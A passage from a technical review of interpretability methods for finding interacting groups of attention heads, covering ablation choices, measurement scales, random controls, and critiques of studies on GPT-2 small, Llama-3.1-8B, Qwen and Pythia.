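The obvious explanation for the 57% is that it came from forcing the head to an output it never has in normal use, but the choice of reference set could also explain it. The mean was taken over the same sequences, all of which contain a repeat. If head 3 writes the same "this is a repeat" signal on all of them, the signal is part of the average, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Mean ablation removes only what varies within the reference set, so the set should include texts that don't call for the behaviour. On IOI, the choice of reference set mattered little for most components. When Li and Janson averaged over sentences with random distinct names instead of ordinary IOI sentences, the median ratio of optimal to mean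 ablation damage changed only from 33.0% to 31.7%.

Park and colleagues had a related problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In a pilot, they mean-ablated two sets of five heads, one from circuits that appeared with the reasoning training and one from circuits of the model before it. Both sets lowered the score on AMC, a collection of competition mathematics problems, from about 60 to about 50. They attribute this to the reference average, because worked solutions differ so much in length and content that the average output at a given position mixes unrelated steps. They switched to zero ablation, which they call intentionally aggressive, and interpret its results only as evidence that a model needs a group of heads when the group is removed completely.

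A simpler explanation of their pilot is that the two sets matter about equally for AMC. In the main experiment, which used sets of roughly five to ten heads, zero ablation lowered the AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0 for the reasoning heads and to 53.0 for the heads from the earlier model. So the aggressive method didn't single out the reasoning heads on this benchmark either. Rejecting an ablation because it fails to separate two groups assumes that the groups differ, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

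Mean and resample ablation sometimes give similar results. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They measured how much the head reduces the model's loss on ordinary text, and which kinds of passage account for the reduction. Passages that called for the next item in a sequence accounted for 27% of the reduction under mean ablation and 30% under resample ablation, and acronyms accounted for 8.2% and 6.5%. Because these figures are shares, the total damage may still have differed between the methods. Agreement about one head also doesn't guarantee agreement about a pair.

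### How far the effect of an ablation spreads

After an ordinary, or full, ablation, every later head recomputes its queries, keys and values from the altered residual stream. Pattern-preserving ablation holds the other heads' attention weights fixed. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe it as two runs on the same text. The first run records every head's attention weights in the intact model. The second removes the chosen head and makes the other heads reuse the recorded weights, so the removal can change what later heads pass on but not where they attend.

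Aoyama and Wilcox removed heads one at a time, measured how well the models predicted human reading times, and report that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results. The two should differ a great deal on IOI, because freezing the attention weights would cut off nearly all of the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers. It would also cut the link between a previous-token head and an induction head. Full ablation is therefore the right default for finding coalitions. Pattern-preserving ablation is useful afterwards, because an interaction that disappears under it probably depends on queries or keys.

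Gould and colleagues distinguish a head's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components. To measure the direct effect, they run the model normally and replace the head's output only at the very end. For their successor head, this distinction mattered far more than the choice between mean and resample ablation. Under resampling, next-item passages accounted for 33% of the loss reduction from the direct effect and 5.8% of that from the indirect effect.

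Coalitions show up in the total effect of removing heads, which includes how later components respond to the removal. Direct effects are of little use for finding them. The logits are a linear function of the final residual stream, apart from a normalisation step that rescales it, and each head's output is one term in the sum that makes up that stream. The direct effects of two heads on the logits therefore nearly add up whatever the heads do, so their interaction is close to zero by construction. An experimenter can also remove only part of a head's output and treat the strength of the ablation as a dose.

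### Logits, probabilities and loss

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 2 with either one of two heads removed, and 0 with both removed. The heads' effects add exactly, so their interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. If the model is choosing only between the right answer and the wrong one, the probability of the right answer is 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50 respectively. Removing either head lowers this probability by 0.10, and removing both lowers it by 0.48. The interaction in probability is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.48 = −0.28, so by this measure the heads look like substitutes.

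This happens because a change in logit difference barely moves the probability when it is near 0 or 1, but moves it a lot when it is near 0.5. The size and sign of the distortion therefore depend on the logit difference before ablation. In the table, each head contributes exactly 2 points of logit difference in every row.

| Starting logit difference | Probability with both heads, one, neither | Interaction in probability |
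|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.50 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.02 | +0.28 |

Progressive ablation moves a model down this table because ablating other heads lowers the starting logit difference. An experimenter who measures probability will then see the pair change from substitutes to complements, even though the two heads are doing exactly what they did before.

Accuracy distorts even more, because it depends only on whether the logit difference is above zero. If the difference starts at 3, removing either head leaves the answer right and removing both makes it wrong, so the heads look like perfect substitutes. If it starts at 1, removing either head makes the answer wrong, so they look like perfect complements. Averaging over many prompts smooths the steps but doesn't remove the distortion.

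Cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, is better behaved when the model is confidently wrong. The loss then grows almost in proportion to the fall in logit difference, so head effects that add in logit difference nearly add in loss. This proportionality fails when the model is confidently right. In the first row of the table, removing either head alone raises the loss by 0.11, but removing both raises it by 0.67, which is 3.1 times the sum of the separate increases.

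Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predicted probabilities have moved from the intact model's, is a common choice in circuit discovery, and Li and Janson use it to score their circuits. For small changes in the logits it is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k p_k (\delta_k - \bar{\delta})^2$$

where pₖ is the intact model's probability for token k, δₖ is the change in that token's logit, and δ̄ is the average change weighted by pₖ. Because the changes are squared, doubling them quadruples the divergence. If two heads each shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, and each shift alone gives a divergence of D, both together give 4D. The additivity ratio is 4D / 2D = 2, although the heads don't interact. Two unrelated shifts give a ratio near 1, and two that cancel give a ratio near 0. So for small effects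 the ratio mostly shows whether two heads push the output in the same direction. Large shifts can take it past 2, and in the first row of the table it is 4.1.

If the ratio of 1.9 for the backup name movers came from KL divergence, it would therefore not be evidence of substitution. Joint KL divergence is still a reasonable measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model, which is what Li and Janson needed to measure.

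Logit difference is the strongest candidate for the main measure, because the effects of heads that contribute separate terms to the logits add up, and they still add up after averaging over prompts. The wrong answer has to be fixed in advance, because the strongest wrong option can change between ablations. Shreyas and colleagues subtracted the logit of the strongest wrong option. Suppose the right option has a logit of 5 and two wrong ones have logits of 1. Removing one head raises the first wrong option to 3, and removing the other head raises the second to 3. The margin falls from 4 to 2 when either head is removed, and is also 2 when both are removed. The interaction is 2 + 2 − 2 = +2, so the heads look complementary even though each affects a different option. This could account for some of the apparent dependence between heads and MLP neurons in AlphaMed-8B.

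A logit difference also leaves out every token except two, so loss and accuracy should be reported with it. Gould and colleagues collected the passages in which the successor head in Pythia-1.4B raised the correct token's logit more than any other head did. Almost none involved copying an earlier token, yet copying accounted for roughly a tenth of the head's direct loss reduction under resampling. The two figures use different selections of text, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the logit result alone would have left out one of the head's uses. If an interaction appears in loss, probability or accuracy but not in the logit difference, it is most likely an effect of the measurement scale.

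### Matched random controls

Removing several heads at once may damage a model whichever heads they are. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues found that zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, from 30.0 to 26.6, or about one problem. Zeroing heads from circuits for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, lowered the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. One of the four is GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing should earn some points, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the TriviaQA heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 50.0.

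Those comparison heads came from other circuits, so they don't show what removing an arbitrary set of heads would do. Testing that requires matched random controls, which are sets of the same size drawn at random from the same layers. The sizes should match because removing more heads usually does more damage, and the layers should match because an early head feeds everything above it, while a head in the last layer can affect little besides the output. The controls should also use the same prompts and replacement method.

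The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose that an experimenter ranks a candidate coalition and n random sets by the size of their effects. If the candidate were just another random set, it would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, and its chance of coming first would be 1/(n + 1). More generally, if k of the random sets have an effect at least as large as the candidate's, the p-value, the probability of ranking that high by chance, is

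$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

With five controls, the p-value can't go below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the effect. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. An experimenter who tests ten candidates and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive needs p = 0.005 for each, which takes at least 199 controls.

A small model may not have many matched control sets. In GPT-2 small, two of the three name movers are in layer 9 and one is in layer 10. Excluding every head in the IOI circuit leaves eight heads in layer 9 and six in layer 10. These form 28 × 6 = 168 matched sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/169, or about 0.006. Keeping the other circuit heads in the pool gives 495 sets and a harder comparison, since some of those heads matter for the task. The experimenter should choose the pool before seeing any results.

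Comparing a group with random sets matched by size and layer is enough to show that the group is unusually important, but not that its members interact unusually strongly. Most heads have almost no effect on any particular task, so most random sets have interactions near zero. Nearly any set of influential heads will have larger interactions, if only because small departures from additivity grow with the size of the effects. A stricter control also matches the heads' single-ablation effects, at least roughly. Perfect substitutes have single-ablation effects near zero, so ordinary random sets are suitable controls for them. Complements have large single-ablation effects, so the stricter match may leave only a handful of sets. In that case, it is better to report the candidate group's interaction beside theirs without a p-value.

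Searching for a coalition adds another source of error, because the best of a thousand candidates gets part of its score by chance. Measuring the selected coalition and the controls again on prompts that the search didn't use removes this bias.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Simple; needs no reference texts | Removes constants that later layers rely on |
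| Mean ablation | Keeps the constants; a good default when the prompts share a template | Keeps any signal common to the whole reference set |
| Resample ablation | Uses outputs that the head really produces | Inserts information from another text |
| Optimal ablation | Does the least damage beyond removing information | Needs fitting for every subset; may bring out unused mechanisms |
| Full ablation | Lets later heads change where they attend | Doesn't show which route an interaction takes |
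| Pattern-preserving ablation | Helps to identify the route | Hides interactions through queries and keys |
| Logit difference | Separate contributions add up | Ignores all but two tokens |
| Loss and accuracy | Show whether the effect matters for the model's predictions | Can make additive heads appear to interact |
| Random sets matched by size and layer | Show whether a group is unusually important | Too weak a test for interaction among influential heads |
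| Sets also matched by single effects | Test for interaction itself | Few such sets may exist |

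## Searching for coalitions by ablating many subsets

The time needed for each evaluation of v limits how many subsets of heads an experimenter can measure. Aghilar and colleagues took about 21 minutes on a single CPU to evaluate 1,024 subsets on each of five samples of 30 prompts, or roughly a quarter of a second per evaluation. At that speed, evaluating the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would take 43 minutes, the 487,344 triples would take another 33 hours, and all 2 × 10⁴³ subsets would take more than 10³⁵ years.

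Ablating every subset is possible only for a small set of heads. A search over many heads has to skip nearly all the subsets, and the choice of which ones to skip determines which coalitions it can miss.

### Every subset of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from the IOI circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each for induction (5.5), duplicate tokens (3.0) and previous tokens (4.11). For each of the 1,024 subsets, they mean-ablated the heads outside it, using averages from 30 sentences in which no name repeats. Their loss is the negative logit difference, so the interactions are in units of logit difference.

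Once all the scores are in a table, every interaction among the ten heads can be computed by subtraction. Each of the 45 pairs has 256 contexts, which gives 11,520 pair interactions. A pair's synergy and redundancy are its extreme interaction values over those contexts. Aghilar and colleagues report both, averaged over pairs with the same roles.

| Roles | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
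| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Most of this fits the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The strongest synergy, 0.383, is between induction heads and the S-inhibition heads that use their output. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, is between the duplicate-token head and the induction head, which both signal that "John" has occurred before. Those two heads don't complement each other in any of the 256 contexts. The agreement with the known circuit is encouraging because the calculation uses only ablation scores, not attention patterns.

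The name movers fit the expected pattern less well. S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, so the two roles should be strongly complementary, but their redundancy is nearly as large as their synergy. This is likely because other heads that can copy names were still active.

The paper doesn't state whether the 134 heads outside the table stayed intact, but we can infer from its scores that they did. Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 heads, and the scores for adding a single head to an otherwise ablated set changed a great deal. Head 8.6 went from 0.467 to 0.017, and head 9.9 from −0.052 to −0.525. If both runs had ablated every other head in the model, these scores would have been about the same. In the ten-head table, "all the others ablated" must therefore mean that only the other nine heads were ablated, while the backup and negative name movers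 were still active.

This matters for the result that Aghilar and colleagues emphasise most: heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 are nearly invisible one at a time but contribute substantially in combination. Added alone, they change the logit difference by −0.235, −0.052 and −0.020. In their most favourable contexts, they add 0.783, 0.534 and 0.441. But "one at a time" here means adding a head to a model that lacks the other nine. A name mover without S-inhibition heads has little information about which name to copy, so a low score is expected from the published circuit. The more common test removes one head from the intact model. The 1,024 scores include the results of that test, but the paper's tables don't list them. Head 10.0 is also not that invisible, since its −0.235 is slightly larger in magnitude than the 0.222 of S-inhibition head 7.3.

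Head 9.6 is stranger because Wang and colleagues identified it as one of the three name movers, yet in the ten-head table it never adds more than 0.191 to the logit difference, and in one context it subtracts 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to a known role as a "backup/anti-name-mover", but Wang and colleagues did not give it that role. Heads outside the table could be responsible, since backups could compensate for 9.6 when it is absent and negative name movers could oppose it when it is present. This explanation is also uncertain, because adding many of those heads to the set raises the largest contribution of 9.6 only to 0.346.

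Some of the paper's claims conflict with its tables. It names 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with a synergy minus redundancy of 0.193, but the four pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads average 0.380, so at least one of them must score higher. It also describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but in the ten-head table, synergy is larger than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. In the 26-head run, redundancy is larger, with synergy of 0.203 against redundancy of 0.236 for name movers, and 0.148 against 0.158 for S-inhibition heads. Whether heads with the same role mainly complement or replace each other thus depends on which heads are in the set. Between induction and S-inhibition heads, synergy is larger than redundancy in both sets, at 0.475 against 0.045 with 26 heads.

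The larger run has weaknesses too. Because there are 67 million subsets, it almost certainly used only a sample, which can miss the most extreme contexts. Its 26 heads also differ slightly from the published circuit, with 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 in place of 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9.

### Groups of heads as players

Larger models have too many heads for such a table, even within one layer. Qu and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, in which several heads in a layer share the same keys and values. To get around this limit, they treated each such group of heads as one player, the unit that is either present or absent. This gave eight players per layer, and they analysed each layer separately.

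For Llama, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, the whole analysis requires testing 32 × 256 = 8,192 subsets. If each player were a single head, one layer alone would have about 4 billion. Running all 8,192 subsets on 300 validation prompts still takes about 2.5 million model runs per dataset. The shortcut also can't detect interactions between layers, such as the link from a previous-token head to an induction head, or interactions among the four heads inside a player.

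The score is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)). To remove a player, Qu and colleagues multiply its attention scores by 0.00001 before the softmax, so that its heads attend almost equally to every position. Each removed head still outputs an average over the tokens of the current prompt, so it supplies some information about the prompt, which a mean-ablated head does not.

Qu and colleagues then computed the Harsanyi dividend of every subset of players in each layer. A few subsets had clearly positive dividends, most had dividends near zero, and some had negative ones. They show this in plots of the sorted values but give no threshold or percentage, so calling the dividends "sparse" is a judgement by eye.

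They interpret the negative dividends as competition between heads and suggest that this might help explain conflicts in a model's knowledge. But dividends can be negative without competition. Two heads that supply the same information are substitutes, so their dividend is negative even when they agree perfectly. For three or more heads, a negative dividend may only correct for double counting in the smaller subsets, as in the earlier example of one head that supplies two others.

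Qu and colleagues used the dividends to modify the models. In each layer, they left the group with the largest dividend unchanged. In the remaining heads, they cut the attention to any token other than the first that received more than 0.1 of the attention on average. They cut it by 90% and spread the removed attention over the other tokens. Average accuracy on eight text classification datasets rose from 66.5% to 77.0% for Llama and from 74.8% to 80.3% for the largest Qwen model. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the gains were 1.7 to 2.9 points.

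These gains are only indirect evidence that the dividends identify real coalitions. Smoothing the attention of every head made accuracy worse than in the unmodified model, so leaving some heads alone matters. But the experiments lack a control that leaves alone a random group of the same size, which would test the choice of heads. Part of the improvement may also come from correcting a bias in how the model answers. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into six categories, Llama started at 11.6%, below the roughly 17% expected from guessing, and rose to 43.8%.

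Qu and colleagues also report that their change raised the sum of all the dividends in a layer, for example from −3.93 to 371.50 in Llama's first layer, and take this as a sign of more cooperation. But the sum doesn't measure cooperation, because it always equals the intact model's score (or its gain over the model with that layer fully ablated, if the empty set is left out), regardless of how much the heads interact. Log odds of 371.5 would mean the probability of a wrong answer was about 10⁻¹⁶¹, so the plotted values must have been rescaled or added over many prompts.

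### Random subsets and a fitted surrogate

An experimenter needs to study many heads together to find interactions between layers. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with 96 heads at a time in *ProxySPEX*. They evaluated a random sample of subsets and fitted a surrogate, a model that takes little compute to run and predicts the score from the list of heads kept, then calculated the interactions from it.

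Five thousand scores can't determine 2⁹⁶ unknowns, so the method works only if the interactions have some simple structure. SPEX, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, assumes that a small number of interactions account for most of the score. With 100 features, it needs about 20,000 evaluations to find interactions among up to five of them. ProxySPEX also assumes a hierarchy, in which a large interaction among several features usually comes with large interactions among their subsets. According to Butler and colleagues, ProxySPEX predicts a model's output as well as SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations.

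Their evidence for a hierarchy comes from words and image patches. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took each of the strongest interactions and removed one feature at a time. In more than 80% of cases, the smaller set was also among the strongest. They didn't run this test on attention heads, which may be organised differently.

Both methods describe the score through its Fourier coefficients. For n heads, the coefficient of a set T is

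$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

For a pair, this is one quarter of the interaction, averaged over every context with equal weight:

$$F(\{i,j\}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\, \text{average of } I_C(i,j) \text{ over all } C$$

The sign therefore has the same meaning as before.

ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees as its surrogate. A decision tree predicts the score through a series of tests, each of which checks whether one head is present. Boosting fits hundreds or thousands of small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree that tests three heads along one path to a prediction can represent an interaction among them.

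The coefficients of a tree follow from a simple recursion. Suppose a behaviour is worth one point and needs both a and b. A tree can represent it by asking whether a is present and, if so, whether b is. The calculation starts from the lower question. It assigns half the sum of the two branches to the empty set and half their difference, absent minus present, to the head in the question. The branches for b are 0 and 1, so F(∅) = ½ and F(b) = −½. Repeating the step for a, whose "absent" branch is 0, gives

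- F(∅) = ¼
- F(a) = −¼ and F(b) = −¼
- F(ab) = +¼

Multiplying the last coefficient, F(ab), by four gives +1, the interaction found earlier for two complements. If either head alone is enough, F(ab) is −¼ instead. The surrogate's coefficients are the sums of the coefficients of all the trees, and ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough in the sentiment and captioning tasks.

Trees choose splits greedily, one at a time, so they fail on functions like the three-input XOR, where splitting on any one or two inputs doesn't improve the prediction and nothing leads the tree to the third. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do poorly on artificial functions built from ten random sets of five features with no smaller interactions. The behaviour that needs any two of three heads also breaks the hierarchy, since its triple coefficient is nonzero and its pair coefficients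 are all zero. It is easier for a tree, though, because each head has an effect on its own that the first split can use.

### What random subsets can detect

A rough calculation shows how many subsets are enough. Suppose an experimenter evaluates N random subsets, each keeping every head with probability ½. For any pair of heads, the subsets fall into four groups of about N/4: those with both heads, with each head alone and with neither. Combining the four group averages estimates the pair's average interaction. For an interaction among m heads there are 2ᵐ groups, and the standard error is about

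$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2^m \sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the score across subsets. With N = 5,000, this is 0.06σ for a pair, 0.11σ for a triple and 0.45σ for five heads. The number of heads under study doesn't appear in the formula, because every evaluation provides information about every pair. A good surrogate can do better, since it accounts for some of the variation that other heads cause.

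An experimenter who cares about only a few pairs can do much better by choosing a random context and evaluating all four combinations of the pair within it. On the ten IOI heads, Aghilar and colleagues found that this reduced the variance by a factor of 108 to 9,807 (median 886) compared with drawing a separate context for each of the four scores, because scores differ far more between contexts than within one. But the evaluations for one pair are of little use for most others.

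Ablating random subsets also measures interactions in a heavily damaged model. With 96 heads, a random subset nearly always removes between 33 and 63 of them, and a sample of 5,000 will practically never include one that removes fewer than ten. The resulting interactions are averages over contexts in which about half the heads are gone. Measuring every pair of heads from the intact model instead takes 4,657 evaluations, slightly fewer than Butler and colleagues used. The two approaches may well disagree, because they measure interactions in different contexts and a pair can be substitutes in one context and complements in another.

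### ProxySPEX on attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, with 96 heads in each group. They scored each subset by the model's accuracy on the first 120 questions with the other heads set to zero. One evaluation took about 1.7 seconds on an H100 GPU, so 5,000 subsets took about two and a half hours per group.

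They tested the surrogate by pruning. An optimiser used it to search for the best set of heads of a given size, and they measured the pruned model's accuracy on the 111 held-out questions. They compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that gives each head a single coefficient, shrinks many of the coefficients to zero and has no interaction terms, and with the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than both at all three sizes and in all three groups of layers.

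The test is fair because it uses held-out questions, and the consistent advantage over LASSO suggests that the surrogate found interactions that matter for pruning. But with 111 questions, the accuracy of one pruned model has a standard error of four or five points, and the nine comparisons aren't independent because they use the same questions. The test also provides little evidence about any particular coalition. Getting that evidence would require directly measuring the four scores for each of the surrogate's strongest pairs.

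Butler and colleagues also divided the surrogate's "spectral energy", the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients, among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. The share from interactions increased markedly in the deeper layers, especially the share from interactions within a layer. They show the shares in a chart and give no figures in the text.

Such shares are easy to misread. Squaring removes the sign, so complements and substitutes count alike. A share also looks smaller than the dependence it describes. When a behaviour needs both of two heads, each is useless alone, yet the interaction accounts for only a third of the energy, because F(a), F(b) and F(ab) are all ¼ in size. There are also more possible pairs across layers than within them. Three layers of 32 heads contain 3,072 pairs across layers and 1,488 within a layer, so if pair interactions were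 spread evenly, about 33% of their energy would fall within layers. "Across layers" here covers only three adjacent layers, so an interaction between layer 2 and layer 15 would not show up.

The ablation method itself adds interactions between heads in the same layer. After zeroing some heads, Butler and colleagues multiplied the layer's remaining output by the total number of heads divided by the number kept. In a layer with two heads that each add 1 to some quantity, the total is 2 with both heads, 1 × 2 = 2 with one, and 0 with neither. The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, so two independent heads look like perfect substitutes. The effect is much weaker in a layer of 32 heads. If 15 other heads were kept and the score depended linearly on the layer's output, the artificial interaction would be about 6% of the sum of the two heads' separate effects. That is too little to explain a large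 share, but it affects every pair within a layer and no pair across layers.

Using accuracy can also make heads whose effects are additive appear to interact. With 120 questions, accuracy changes in steps of 0.83 percentage points, which could distort the results most where heads have small effects. Repeating the analysis with logit differences instead of accuracy, and without the multiplication, would show how much of the pattern in the deeper layers remains.

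### Sufficient sets and learned gates

Pruning looks for a small set of heads that preserves a behaviour. Some methods search for such sets directly, without estimating interactions. K-MSHC looks for a minimal set of heads that is sufficient for a task. Causal head gating learns a gate for each head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. In a typical gating method, gradient descent adjusts all the gates together, with a penalty on open gates so that heads the task doesn't need are switched off. Both can handle many more heads than an exhaustive table can, and are useful for making a shortlist.

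The simplest cases show that neither a sufficient set nor a gate value is evidence that heads interact. In the table, the penalty is small compared with the score, and a set is sufficient if it keeps the full score.

| Behaviour | Interaction | Smallest sufficient set | Gates under a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads a and b add 1 point each | 0 | a and b | Both open |
| Needs both a and b | +1 | a and b | Both open |
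| Either a or b is enough | −1 | a alone, or b alone | Often one open, one closed |
| Neither matters | 0 | Empty | Both closed |

In the search's result, heads whose effects simply add look the same as heads that depend on each other. Substitutes are a worse problem, because the search drops one of them and the two never appear together. Which one it keeps may depend on the random starting point. Gates can also settle between 0 and 1. If two heads each supply 1 unit of something and later layers need a total of 1, gates of 0.5 and 0.5 work as well as 1 and 0 and carry the same penalty. Both heads then look moderately important.

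Repeating the penalised training from different starting points helps distinguish substitutes from irrelevant heads, since a substitute's gate should be open in some runs and an irrelevant head's in none. Replacing the penalty with a reward for open gates doesn't help, because the gates of both will open.

Two sufficient sets are evidence of interaction if they have no heads in common. If either set alone preserves the full score and the model scores 0 when both are ablated, the sets are substitutes, just as two single heads would be. An experimenter can look for such a pair by finding one sufficient set, excluding its heads and searching again. To find out how the heads inside a set depend on each other, the experimenter has to measure its subsets, which is easy for a set of ten heads but impossible for a set of fifty.

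### Choosing by number of heads and budget

A limit on the number of evaluations affects each method differently. Adding one head doubles the number of evaluations needed for an exhaustive table, while the number needed to measure all pairs grows with the square of the number of heads. The number of random subsets needed depends on the size of the smallest interaction worth finding.

| Evaluations | Every subset of | Every pair among | Standard error from random subsets (pair, triple) |
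|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 heads | 44 heads | 0.13σ, 0.25σ |
| 5,000 | 12 heads | 99 heads | 0.06σ, 0.11σ |
| 100,000 | 16 heads | 446 heads | 0.013σ, 0.025σ |

At the speeds above, 5,000 evaluations take about 20 minutes for GPT-2 small on a CPU and two and a half hours for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100.

With up to about a dozen heads, an exhaustive table is the obvious choice because it contains every interaction in every context. With up to a few hundred, measuring all the pairs from the intact model is usually feasible and needs no assumptions about structure. Its one serious weakness is that it can miss coalitions of three or more heads that back each other up. If any one of three heads is enough for a behaviour, removing one or two of them does no damage, so every pair has an interaction of zero. Random subsets would reveal this coalition, since one in eight lacks all three heads. When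 backups are likely, random subsets are worth using as well, or the pairs can be measured again with the most important heads already removed.

Random subsets have a similar limit, but it applies to larger groups. Eleven heads that can all replace each other are ablated together in one subset out of 2,048, or about two or three times in a sample of 5,000. Groups of this size are a realistic possibility, as the three name movers and eight backups on IOI show, although those heads are not perfect substitutes.

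The share of heads kept becomes important when the search covers a whole model. Measuring all 523,776 pairs of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about ten days on one H100. Butler and colleagues use up to 8n log₂ n random subsets for n features, a rule of thumb that gives 81,920 subsets here, or about 39 hours. But if each subset removed half the heads, the model would probably answer at random regardless of which half was removed, leaving nothing to measure. Removing 10% of the heads at a time would keep the model working, but both heads of any given pair would be removed together in only about 820 of the 81,920 subsets.

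The methods also work in sequence. Random subsets, pairs, sufficient sets or gates can reduce hundreds of heads to a shortlist of ten or twelve, and an exhaustive table can then show how those heads depend on each other. The table should use new prompts to avoid selection bias. A table for twelve heads takes 4,096 evaluations, which would add little compute to the search. Nobody appears to have published this combination for attention heads.

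## Proposing groups from activity or weights and testing them by ablation

All the searches so far use ablation to find their candidates. It takes less compute to run the intact model once over a batch of prompts, or just read its weights, and compute a statistic for every pair of heads. The heads are then grouped by this statistic, and only the few groups that look promising are tested by ablation. For GPT-2 small, this could replace 10,296 pair ablations with one ordinary run and a few dozen ablations. However, the statistic may be only weakly related to what the heads do together.

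### Clustering heads by when they focus

Xu (2026) tried this on three small open models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, in the unreplicated preprint *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu records each head's largest attention weight at one position. This weight is near 1 when the head attends almost entirely to one token, and low when it spreads its attention out. Xu then splits each head's values at their median, assigning s = +1 to the half of the prompts where the head is more focused and s = −1 to the other half.

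To find heads that are focused on the same prompts, Xu fits a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets made of atoms that point up or down. It predicts the state of each head i from the states of all the others:

$$\log \frac{P(s_i=+1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i=-1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly heads i and j are associated once the model has accounted for every other head. If heads a and b both follow head c and are otherwise unrelated, they are correlated, but their coupling is near zero. Xu estimates the couplings with one logistic regression per head. Spectral clustering then divides the heads into 4 to 12 groups so that strong couplings mostly fall inside groups.

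The largest attention weight shows how focused a head is but not where it attends, so heads that attend to different tokens can end up in one group. The median split also exaggerates small differences. A previous-token head whose largest weight is always between 0.98 and 0.99 still gets +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest. Because the clustering ignores the sign of each coupling, it also groups heads when one tends to be focused on the prompts where the other is not.

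Labels affect which group gets tested, although Xu calls the method unsupervised. The labels come from Xu's earlier work, which classified heads by the position they attend to, such as the previous token or the first token. Xu chooses the number of clusters that gives the best agreement with these labels, then selects one cluster using a score that is higher when members share a label, are strongly coupled and form a group of suitable size. Heads with a clear attention pattern may matter more than average whether or not they are coupled. Controls with the same labels, drawn from other clusters, would show whether the heads' coupling adds to the effect of ablating them.

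### The closure test

Xu then runs what the paper calls a closure test, which zeroes the outputs of the chosen heads and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. For a group to pass, ablating it must raise the loss and lower both accuracy and the logit of the correct token. At least one of these changes must also lie more than 1.8 standard deviations from the random sets' average, and at most one random set may raise the loss as much as the group does.

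| Model and prompts | Heads ablated | Change in loss | Change in loss, controls | Change in correct token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 in layers 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 in layers 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 |
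| OLMoE, prompts used for clustering | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, other prompts | The same 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | +0.24 |

All four groups from the dense models, Pythia and OLMo, pass. The five OLMo heads (0, 1, 2, 10 and 13 of layer 0) form the tightest cluster, with couplings 5.8 times as strong inside the group as outside it. Removing them raises the loss by 1.85, three times the average for other sets of five heads in the same layer.

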